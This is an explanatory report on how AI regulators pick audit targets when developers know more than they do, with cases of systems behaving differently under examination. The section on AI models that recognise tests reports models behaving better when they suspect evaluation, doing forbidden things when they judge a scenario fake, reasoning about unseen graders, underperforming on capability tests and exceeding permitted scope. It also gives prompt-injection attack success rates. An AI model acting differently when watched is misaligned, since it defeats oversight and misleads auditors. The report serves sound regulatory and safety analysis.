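# How regulators choose which AI systems to audit when the developer knows more than they do

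## What regulators can audit and what they do not know

Governments in Europe and the United States now require companies that build artificial intelligence to meet rules on safety and transparency, and some have given regulators the power to check compliance. Regulators check mainly through audits, in which they or someone acting for them examine whether an AI system in a particular use meets a rule or a claim about it. There are far fewer auditors than systems, so regulators must choose which systems to audit. Most of the people who could tell them where to look work for the companies being audited.

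The word "audit" covers quite different activities. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They count evaluations, inspections and monitoring as audits, and they separate audits of a company's governance, of its security and of the AI model itself. In every case, somebody has to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues also describe a "perennial information problem", in which the auditor needs information that the audited company controls and then has to verify what the company hands over.

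The *developer* is the company that builds an AI system and answers to the regulator for it. If another company puts the system to use, that company is the *deployer*. A *deployment* is an AI model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and users in one particular use. A hospital's triage assistant and a bank's customer chatbot may run on the same model and still be two deployments, with different filters and different consequences of failure. A developer's internal use of its own model, such as to write code, is also a deployment. *Private information* means facts relevant to the audit that the developer or its staff know and the regulator does not.

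### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists model this situation with a principal, who sets the terms, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats the regulator as the principal and the firm as the agent. Its running example is a bank that trains an algorithm to approve or refuse loans. The bank wants profit, while the regulator also cares about fairness or the stability of the financial system.

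*Hidden type* is something already true of the developer or its system when the regulator sets the rules, and that only the developer knows. For example, a company may have found in its own tests that its model refuses to write malware when a request looks like a safety test but complies when the request looks like ordinary work. *Hidden action* is what the developer does out of the regulator's sight once the rules exist. For example, a company that knows which accounts belong to the auditors could serve them a version with stricter filters than its customers get, or move its monitoring staff to other work the week after the audit closes. Economists call the problem caused by hidden type adverse selection, and the problem caused by hidden action moral hazard.

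The distinction matters for choosing targets. When the problem is hidden type, the regulator needs to find out which systems are bad, so it benefits from anything that leads developers or their staff to reveal what they know. To deter hidden action, the regulator needs developers to expect that a breach will leave them worse off. That expectation depends on the chances that an audit happens and that it detects the breach, and it can keep a company honest even if the regulator never learns that the company was tempted. Real cases often involve both problems. The company with the malware flaw, for example, still has to decide whether to repair, report or disguise it.

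Gillis and colleagues assume in their formal model that the regulator and the firm both learn what the training data contain and what conditions the algorithm meets in use, so the cost of checking is what mainly limits the regulator. That assumption may be reasonable for a loan algorithm, but the developer of a large language model has internal test results, logs and abandoned versions that regulators can see only if someone hands them over.

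### Who in the company knows what

A developer's knowledge is divided among its staff. Safety researchers know which dangerous behaviours turned up in experiments, including in versions that never reached a customer. The engineers who configure the servers know whether outside testers get the same instructions, filters and tools as paying users, while safety researchers may only assume that they do. Legal and policy staff know what the company has told regulators and why it chose that wording, but often don't know whether the statement is still true after a recent update. Senior managers work from summaries, and they can sign a false statement in good faith if nobody has combined what these groups know.

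Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, a company's legal representatives or its lawyers answer requests for information about a model. They themselves know mainly what the company has said, so the regulator learns what the engineers know only if they ask the engineers.

A company does not know everything about its own system. The bank in the loan example cannot tell at the training stage which borrowers will apply, and a model's developer cannot foresee every instruction that a deployer will add. Some behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. The model may also mislead its developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and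 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rewarding a company for candour cannot reveal facts it does not know, so someone has to examine the system.

### What exactly the regulator picks

An *audit target* can be a company, a model, a deployment, a period of time or a set of records, and one audit usually involves several of these choices. A large developer may have several models on the market and others that only its own staff use, so choosing a company still leaves a choice of model. The choice of deployment determines which instructions, safeguards and users the auditor examines. Developers can change a filter within hours, so an auditor who tests the current system learns little about how it ran months earlier. No auditor can read every log of a service with millions of users, so someone has to decide which conversations, incident tickets or test reports to open.

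Gillis and colleagues treat timing more coarsely. They separate the stage a rule targets from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance, and each can fall before training, between training and release, or after release. They see most promise in rules about the finished algorithm, which a regulator can check before anyone uses it. Inspecting a bank's algorithm lets the regulator judge the bank's own decision before any harm occurs, whereas judging the bank only by its loan losses may punish it for a bad economy. They caution that inspecting a complex algorithm may take far more work than counting defaults. If the concern is concealment, another drawback is that a developer always knows a pre-release examination is coming, so this is also the easiest time to prepare the system to look good.

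Regulators of the most advanced models have little need to choose which companies to audit. Illinois requires a yearly audit of every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous year. Few companies meet both conditions, so a regulator with ten audits a year could cover them all. Someone still has to choose which of a developer's many deployments the auditor examines, over which weeks and through which logs. A company can be certain of an audit and still run very little risk that the auditor finds the one deployment that breaks the rules. Authorities that supervise deployers, such as employers, banks and hospitals, still have to choose which ones to audit because there are so many.

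### Who can open an AI audit today

Laws differ on who may open an audit and on what grounds. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026, with European dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Who opens the audit | What the audit covers | What sets it off | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Insufficient information from the developer, or a systemic risk | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
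| EU AI Office | Systems whose developer also built the underlying model; AI in the largest online platforms | The Office's own initiative, or a complaint | Powers in force; high-risk rules still to come |
| National authorities in the EU | Most other AI systems | The authority's own initiative | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Private auditor whom the developer hires (Illinois) | A large frontier developer's compliance with its safety duties | The calendar, once a year | From 1 January 2028 |
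| US federal government | Frontier models before release | The developer's consent | Voluntary |

**Models in the EU.** The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: the Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then require corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in August 2026 that the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when those do not resolve its concerns. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

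The Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a violation. It may ask for whatever is necessary to assess compliance, as long as it states its purpose and a deadline, and a developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. So the Office could choose at random which developers to question, but it could hardly choose models to evaluate for compliance this way, because it would first have to request information and find it insufficient.

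The scientific panel is a body of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the Act's "systemic risk" category. The alert must set out facts and reasons. A simple majority of the members must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 people if all 60 seats are full. Panel members can gather information on their own initiative and ask the Commission to request more from the developer. Unless the Commission does so, they see roughly what any well-informed outsider sees.

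Once an evaluation starts, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the servers that host the model, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. These rights do much to close the information gap for facts stored on computers, but less for what employees know. Because the access request must state its purpose and reasons, the developer knows from the outset that an examination is under way and what it is about, even if it cannot watch the tests.

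The AI Office will not have the staff to do this often. Christoph calls the unit for the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the Office should have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds. The Office has announced one rule of thumb for choosing among companies. Developers that have not signed its voluntary Code of Practice can expect more requests for information than those that have. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed.

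**Systems in the EU.** The AI Office has stronger powers over some products built with these models than over the models themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, grants these powers. It made the Office the sole supervisor of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with some exceptions such as AI in regulated products. For these systems, officials may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations on the spot. An engineer may therefore have to answer an inspector's questions about a chatbot directly, while questions about the underlying model go to the company's representatives and lawyers.

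The Office can inspect only premises in the EU, but several of the largest developers do much of their engineering in the United States. Some national laws also require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach, and the Office would have no good answer if it had chosen the company at random.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The EU's general law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), lets these authorities inspect without notice, which matters a good deal when systems behave better under observation. For now they have limited use for this power, because until December 2027 they can mainly check prohibited practices and transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which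 covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up the national authorities.

Regulators will also depend on others for information. An authority investigating a hiring tool, for example, may be unable to get the information it needs about the general-purpose model inside. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The authority therefore receives the information after both the developer and the Office have decided what matters.

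Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, so regulators don't need to choose whom to audit by suspicion, risk score or lottery. The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

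Lawmakers ask only that the auditor's report describe its method and the information reviewed. They did not specify which deployments, periods or records the auditor should examine. The developer may insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. State officials receive the report with the developer's redactions, so they know less than the auditor, who knows less than the developer.

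California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which Illinois lawmakers modelled much of their text, require no such audit. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these earlier frameworks as relying on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance, through published safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. Under these laws, regulators can learn that something went wrong once the developer has noticed it and judged it reportable.

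Federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to draft a framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has no statutory power to force companies to take part but can pressure them in other ways, as when an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so developers cannot work out beforehand whether their models will qualify for review, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. A lottery would also leave companies uncertain, but each would know its odds and outsiders could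 check the draw.

### A standing example

An invented case shows how much a regulator loses when the systems it audits can tell that they are being audited. The regulator has a register of 100 deployments and can run ten audits a year. Five of the deployments are *scrutiny-dependent*: their behaviour, or the record an outsider can see, improves when someone examines them. In 80% of audits (the *recognition rate*), the system or the company that runs it recognises the audit, and the auditor finds nothing. In the other 20% the auditor always finds the breach, so the *detection rate*, the chance that an audit of a system in breach exposes it, is 20%. A developer gains 2 million euros from a breach and pays a fine of 15 million if caught. That fine is at the low end of what is possible in reality. For general-purpose models, the AI Act's ceiling is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover,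 whichever is higher, and Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Google's parent company Alphabet at more than 9 billion.

Suppose the regulator uses *random selection*, which means that it picks its ten targets by lot, with known probabilities. The chance that it misses all five bad deployments comes from taking them one at a time. Ninety of the 100 places in the register escape audit, so the first bad deployment escapes with probability 90/100. If it does, 89 of the remaining 99 places are safe for the next one, and so on:

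90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.584

The chance that the regulator picks at least one bad deployment is therefore 1 − 0.584, or about 42%.

An audit of a bad deployment fails to expose it 80% of the time. If the regulator picks two bad deployments, both audits fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.36. This assumes that recognition in one audit is independent of recognition in another.

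| Bad deployments among the ten | Chance of this | Chance that an audit exposes at least one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.9% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 36% | 2.5% |
| 3 or more | 0.7% | about 49% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.6% |

The regulator therefore has about a 10% chance of exposing at least one of the five bad deployments in a given year. Each has a 10% chance of being audited, and an audit has a 20% chance of exposing it, so each has a 2% chance of exposure. Multiplying by five gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two exposures twice.

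The regulator also learns very little from a year of clean audits. If audits never raise false alarms, ten audits will all come back clean every time when the register has no bad deployments, and about 90% of the time when it has five. A regulator who initially thought the two cases equally likely would put the chance that the register has no bad deployments at about 53% after ten clean audits.

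## Systems that behave differently when examined

The five bad deployments in the standing example are scrutiny-dependent, which means that either their behaviour or its visible record improves under examination. Improving means coming closer to what the rule, or the company's own claim, requires. For example, a car that pollutes less during a test changes its behaviour. A company that deletes bad entries from a public database before an inspector looks improves the record, but the product may stay as bad as it was.

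The definition does not depend on motive. It covers both deliberate fraud and accidents of training, because an auditor who relies on the examination results makes the same mistake in either case. But the examination itself must cause the difference in behavior. If a chatbot does well in an audit in March and badly in June because its developer replaced the model in May, the developer may have broken a rule, but the chatbot is not scrutiny-dependent.

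### Volkswagen and Uber

US regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Software in the engine's control unit detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls in full. On the road, the software ran them much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

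In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the work, and the results came out in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in the California air regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain Volkswagen's figures.

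The road tests exposed the gap but not its cause. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and it recalled cars for a software update that left their emissions too high. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials about the software that detected emissions tests, against supervisors' instructions. Volkswagen formally admitted using it in September, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. Engineers had begun designing the software in 2006. Some of them objected and a supervisor overruled them, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

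Uber's Greyball tool responded to who the examiner was rather than to the test procedure. Mike Isaac reported in The New York Times in March 2017 that Uber had used it for years, including in cities where officials considered the service illegal. Staff looked for signs that an account belonged to an official, such as where the person opened the app and which payment card they used, and tagged those accounts. The app then showed the tagged users cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. In 2014, inspectors in Portland, Oregon, tried to hail rides to build a case against Uber but could not get one, while ordinary riders got normal service.

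Dozens of people at Uber knew about Greyball, and its legal team had approved it. Regulators learned of it because current and former employees talked to the newspaper and gave it documents. The inspectors in Portland had seen only that cars did not come, which also happens to ordinary customers on busy evenings. Uber at first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including some who meant to harm drivers. Within days it said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators. An AI company would be doing much the same thing if it applied stricter filters to auditors' accounts than to its customers' accounts.

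### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's case is less clear-cut, because its staff removed real scams. Anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram through the company's database, the Ad Library. In December 2025, Reuters used internal documents to report how Meta had handled searches by officials. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the investigation.

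In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads, and Meta feared they would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta's staff realised that the regulators were searching its Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from the library and from Meta's platforms. After a few months they wrote in a memo that they had found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly praised the improvement. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but the Reuters account does not prove that the clean-up was the reason, and the ministry declined to comment.

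Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". They also set searches to show only active ads by default, so that ads Meta had already blocked no longer appeared. And they had Meta's systems rerun the fraud checks on every ad that came up in a new search, so that searching the library triggered a clean-up of the results.

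Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because they also disappear from the platforms. Fewer scams in the library therefore mean fewer scams overall, he said. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

This answers the charge that Meta merely hid the ads. Nobody can fall for a deleted ad, and a regulator would want the company to delete it. But the deletions may still have left regulators unable to judge from their searches how many scams remained. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads running and the regulators' usual keywords bring up 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the country's total falls by 5%, but the regulators see a fall of 100%. Stone's figure for user reports is better evidence, because people report the scams they come across, whether or not regulators search for them. But the number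 of reports also depends on how many people bother to report, and the figure covers all of Meta's measures, so it cannot show what the searches achieved.

In the documents, staff described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the result "regulatory theater". The documents came from staff in finance, legal, public policy and safety, so knowledge of this was widespread. Meta also had much better figures than anyone could get from a keyword search. Before Taiwan introduced stricter rules, for example, staff calculated that about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one company rule on false advertising or banned products.

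### AI models that recognise tests

In the Volkswagen, Uber and Meta cases, people decided to show the examiner something different. An AI model may come to behave differently under examination without anyone deciding that it should. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. Awareness and changed behavior often occur separately.

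*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Anyone can download these models, so researchers can inspect their internals as well as their answers. In the basic experiment, each model read 500 conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

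Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Size made little difference, as a tenfold increase in a model's parameters was associated with a gain of only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions, which developers do to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17. So developers probably strengthen this ability as a side effect of ordinary training.

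Much of the models' apparent awareness of being tested turned out to be sensitivity to layout. Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts in which some test questions looked like casual messages and some real requests looked like exam questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to chance. Rewording questions lowered one model's accuracy at saying whether it was under its developer's oversight from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could still separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly. An auditor who asks a model whether it is being tested may therefore get a wrong answer even when the relevant information is present in the model's internal activity.

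The researchers also measured whether behaviour changed. They call the change the *safety validity gap*:

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

Here S is a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and the subscripts stand for two contexts that differ only in how much they resemble a test. The formula omits the direction of the change, which an auditor needs, so the direction is reported as well.

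One experiment tested a single model on 2,587 pairs of requests, with one version in each pair worded as real and the other as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. Judged by its refusal rate, the model looked less safe in the more artificial setting.

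A broader experiment put 200 harmful requests to 35 models, with four variations in the framing, for 140 comparisons. When an AI judge assessed the answers, 21 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, but only one did when a keyword search was used instead. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance at least as much as telling them about a grader, so they may simply have been responding to higher stakes. However, one mid-sized model complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was framed as hypothetical.

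Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures showed a significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), even after the researchers allowed for size. Recognising a test is therefore different from changing behaviour, and neither can be used to measure the other. The standing example leaves this out by assuming that a recognised audit never finds anything.

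These results have limits for a regulator. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest commercial systems. All the prompts came from an experiment, so nobody observed how the models behaved with real customers. The researchers describe test results as an "optimistic upper bound" on safety, but several of their own results show the opposite, so an auditor cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every score down by a fixed amount.

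### What developers measure in their own models

Most of the public evidence on whether the most advanced models recognize tests comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. Developers mainly look for transcripts in which the model writes that it is being tested. This is the easiest kind of awareness to measure, because researchers or another model can read the transcripts, but the method misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words.

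Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, brought the problem to wider attention. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also noticed this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness explained part of its improvement but not all.

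This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect on its behaviour. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, and did not think the model wanted to fool anyone. An auditor would get a misleading result whether or not the model meant to deceive. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The company explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests and that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

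Later system cards rely more on the models' internals. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

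Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives the most detail. An automated rater looked for training transcripts in which the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. Early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, this happened in most of the long coding tasks. In tasks about safety and good conduct, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness of a grader more worrying in these tasks, because a model that is thinking about who grades its conduct may undermine oversight.

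The company also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English. In one long test, a simulated user became very dependent on the model over many months. The model responded well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and encouraging them to see friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other transcripts, the model apparently took a scenario to be fake and then did what was forbidden. These cases do not show how often unspoken awareness accompanies good or bad conduct, because the researchers mostly studied an early version of the model and chose transcripts that monitoring had already flagged.

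OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about rewards or oversight outside its assigned task. OpenAI considers this harmless in itself but a precondition for evading monitoring, and warns that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on metagaming that appears in the written reasoning. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the card's limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

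One of GPT-6 Astra's best results came from an OpenAI test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted scope when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model may well be better behaved, but it may also have recognised the situation as a test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Developers do not know how inaccurate their measurements of test recognition are. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

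### Three causes and who knows about them

A system's behaviour can differ under examination because the company designed it that way, because staff cleaned up what examiners look at, or because the model learned to behave differently. The cause determines whom a regulator could usefully ask about it.

| Cause | Who inside the company knows | Evidence an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| The company designed the difference (Volkswagen, Greyball) | The engineers who built it and the managers or lawyers who approved it | Code, design documents, witnesses |
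| Staff cleaned up what examiners look at (Meta) | The staff who did the work, though some may see it as ordinary enforcement | Search lists, memos, deletion logs |
| The model learned the difference | Possibly nobody | Experiments that compare test and real use, readings of the model's internals |

Someone who designs a system to behave differently when examined has to know why. Few people may know, but a regulator with access to the code or to one willing witness can find out. When a company instead cleans up what regulators are likely to see, the people involved may honestly disagree about what they are doing. A member of Meta's staff who deleted a scam ad was enforcing the company's rules, and only someone who knew how the team had chosen the search terms could see the effect on regulators. An inspector who asked "Do you hide scam ads from us?" could get a truthful no, and would learn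 more by asking how staff decide which ads to check first.

When a model learns in training to behave differently under examination, there may be no document or witness to show it. Researchers may know that their model often recognises tests but not how it behaves when it fails to recognise one, and engineers and managers may know neither. A fine for deliberate concealment does not apply if nobody concealed anything. If a regulator punished only the differences that a developer knew about, developers would also have a reason not to look for them.

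The causes can overlap. A developer may discover that its system has learned to behave differently when examined and decide not to disclose it, so the regulator faces a hidden action as well as a hidden type. Business Standard also reports Anthropic's warning that a model may underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities either because a person told it to or of its own accord. An auditor would see the same low score in both cases and could tell them apart only from the instructions, the training records or the staff.

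### Differences with innocent explanations

Many gaps between a system's behavior in an audit and in real use have causes other than scrutiny, the simplest being chance. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, an auditor who holds 100 conversations has a 37% probability (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none, even if the chatbot treats auditors and other users alike.

Developers often have good reason to test a model with some protections switched off, to see what the model itself can do. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 tested against attackers who hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. In one coding test, 9.26% of attacks succeeded without the extra safeguard that scans such material and 2.05% with it. In a browser test, the rates were 2.64% without safeguards and zero with the strongest set, and Anthropic's product does not include the unprotected version. An auditor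 who saw only the higher figures would think the product less secure than it is. If a company tested with protections that customers lack, the results would make its product look safer than it is, and the company would need to explain the difference.

Safeguards can even change which model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. In the coding test just described, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. Two auditors who set out to test the same model could therefore mostly measure different ones.

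Outside testers often receive a model before it is finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. Even if it did, the model would not be behaving differently under examination, provided that customers and any later auditor received the same weakened version. Anthropic's motive would be a separate matter for the regulator. Updates after release can also make an old audit result wrong without anyone having misled the auditor.

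A system's results can change because its users or the rules around it change. A bank may try out a chatbot with its own staff and then open it to the public, whose questions are more confused and sometimes hostile. Failures would rise although the system had not changed. Interaksyon reports that when Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, scam ads fell there and Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. The harm elsewhere was real, but a comparison between Taiwan and Thailand would reflect a difference in law, regardless of what Meta did about the Ad Library.

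To show that a system behaves differently because it is being examined, an auditor has to compare the same version, with the same safeguards and kind of user, in the same period, changing only the signs of an examination. Two ways to approach this are simulated deployment, which imitates real work, and sealed samples of past records, which the company can no longer alter. The auditor also needs enough cases to rule out chance. Most of the information about versions, filters and which model answered is in the developer's own logs, so if the developer offers an innocent explanation, the auditor has to check it on the servers. The European Commission now has the power to do this for general-purpose models.

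## Choosing at random or by risk

Comparisons like these take a lot of work, so a regulator can make only a few a year and must choose where. Random selection gives every deployment on the register a known chance of an audit. *Risk-based selection* targets the deployments that seem most likely to be in breach, or most harmful if they are. The regulator needs a signal to identify them, such as complaints, past violations, the industry, or a score that combines many such facts.

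Regulators audit both to find breaches and to deter them. A regulator that mainly wants to find breaches should audit where it expects them. To deter breaches, it must also influence companies it doesn't audit that year. A developer that knows its risk score is low has little to fear if the regulator audits only high scorers, but under random selection any developer might be audited.

### When a breach pays

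Suppose a developer cares only about money. A breach earns it a gain g, which it keeps whether or not the regulator finds out. The regulator audits with probability a, an audit exposes the breach with probability d (the detection rate), and the fine is F. The expected fine is a × d × F, so a breach does not pay when

a × d × F ≥ g

In the standing example, a developer gains 2 million euros from a breach and the fine is 15 million. If developers never recognised an audit, the detection rate would be 100%, and the regulator would have to audit each deployment with a probability of 2/15, or 13.3%, to deter breaches. At a detection rate of 20%, the required probability is 2/(0.2 × 15), or 66.7%. Ten audits among 100 deployments give a probability of only 10%, so a developer in breach expects to pay 10% × 20% × 15 million = 300,000 euros for a gain of 2 million.

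Doubling the detection rate raises the expected fine as much as doubling the number of audits. Neither would be enough, since even ten perfect audits produce an expected fine of only 1.5 million. With ten audits and a detection rate of 20%, the fine would have to be 100 million to offset the 2 million gained from a breach. The AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover would allow that for the largest companies, but they would probably also gain more than 2 million from a breach.

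The regulator could instead announce that it would draw all ten audits from a particular group of 15 deployments. Each of the 15 would then have a 66.7% chance of being audited, which is just enough for deterrence, but the other 85 would have no chance. If developers could not recognise audits, the same ten would be enough for a group of 75.

The formula covers only developers that are tempted to break the rules. The 95 compliant deployments in the running example may belong to companies that have nothing to gain from a breach, or that worry more about lawsuits and reputation than about the regulator.

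Developers respond to the audit rate they believe in, which may differ from the real one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) presents a model in which a simple threshold like the one above holds when the regulator commits to a public audit rate. The model assumes that companies never overestimate a hidden rate, so hiding it can weaken deterrence but not strengthen it. A regulator can publish the rate and still keep the audit dates secret.

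Theorists know less about audits that often miss breaches. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against people who respond strategically, but leaves open the problem of "noisy or partial verification", which includes audits that expose only one breach in five.

### The inspection game

The threshold assumes that the regulator fixes an audit rate in advance and keeps to it. Economists use the *inspection game* to study a regulator that decides each time whether an audit is worth the cost. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which an audit costs the regulator k and catching a breach is worth r, with r larger than k.

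| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaches | Developer gets g − F, regulator gets r − k | Developer gets g, regulator gets 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer gets 0, regulator gets −k | Both get 0 |

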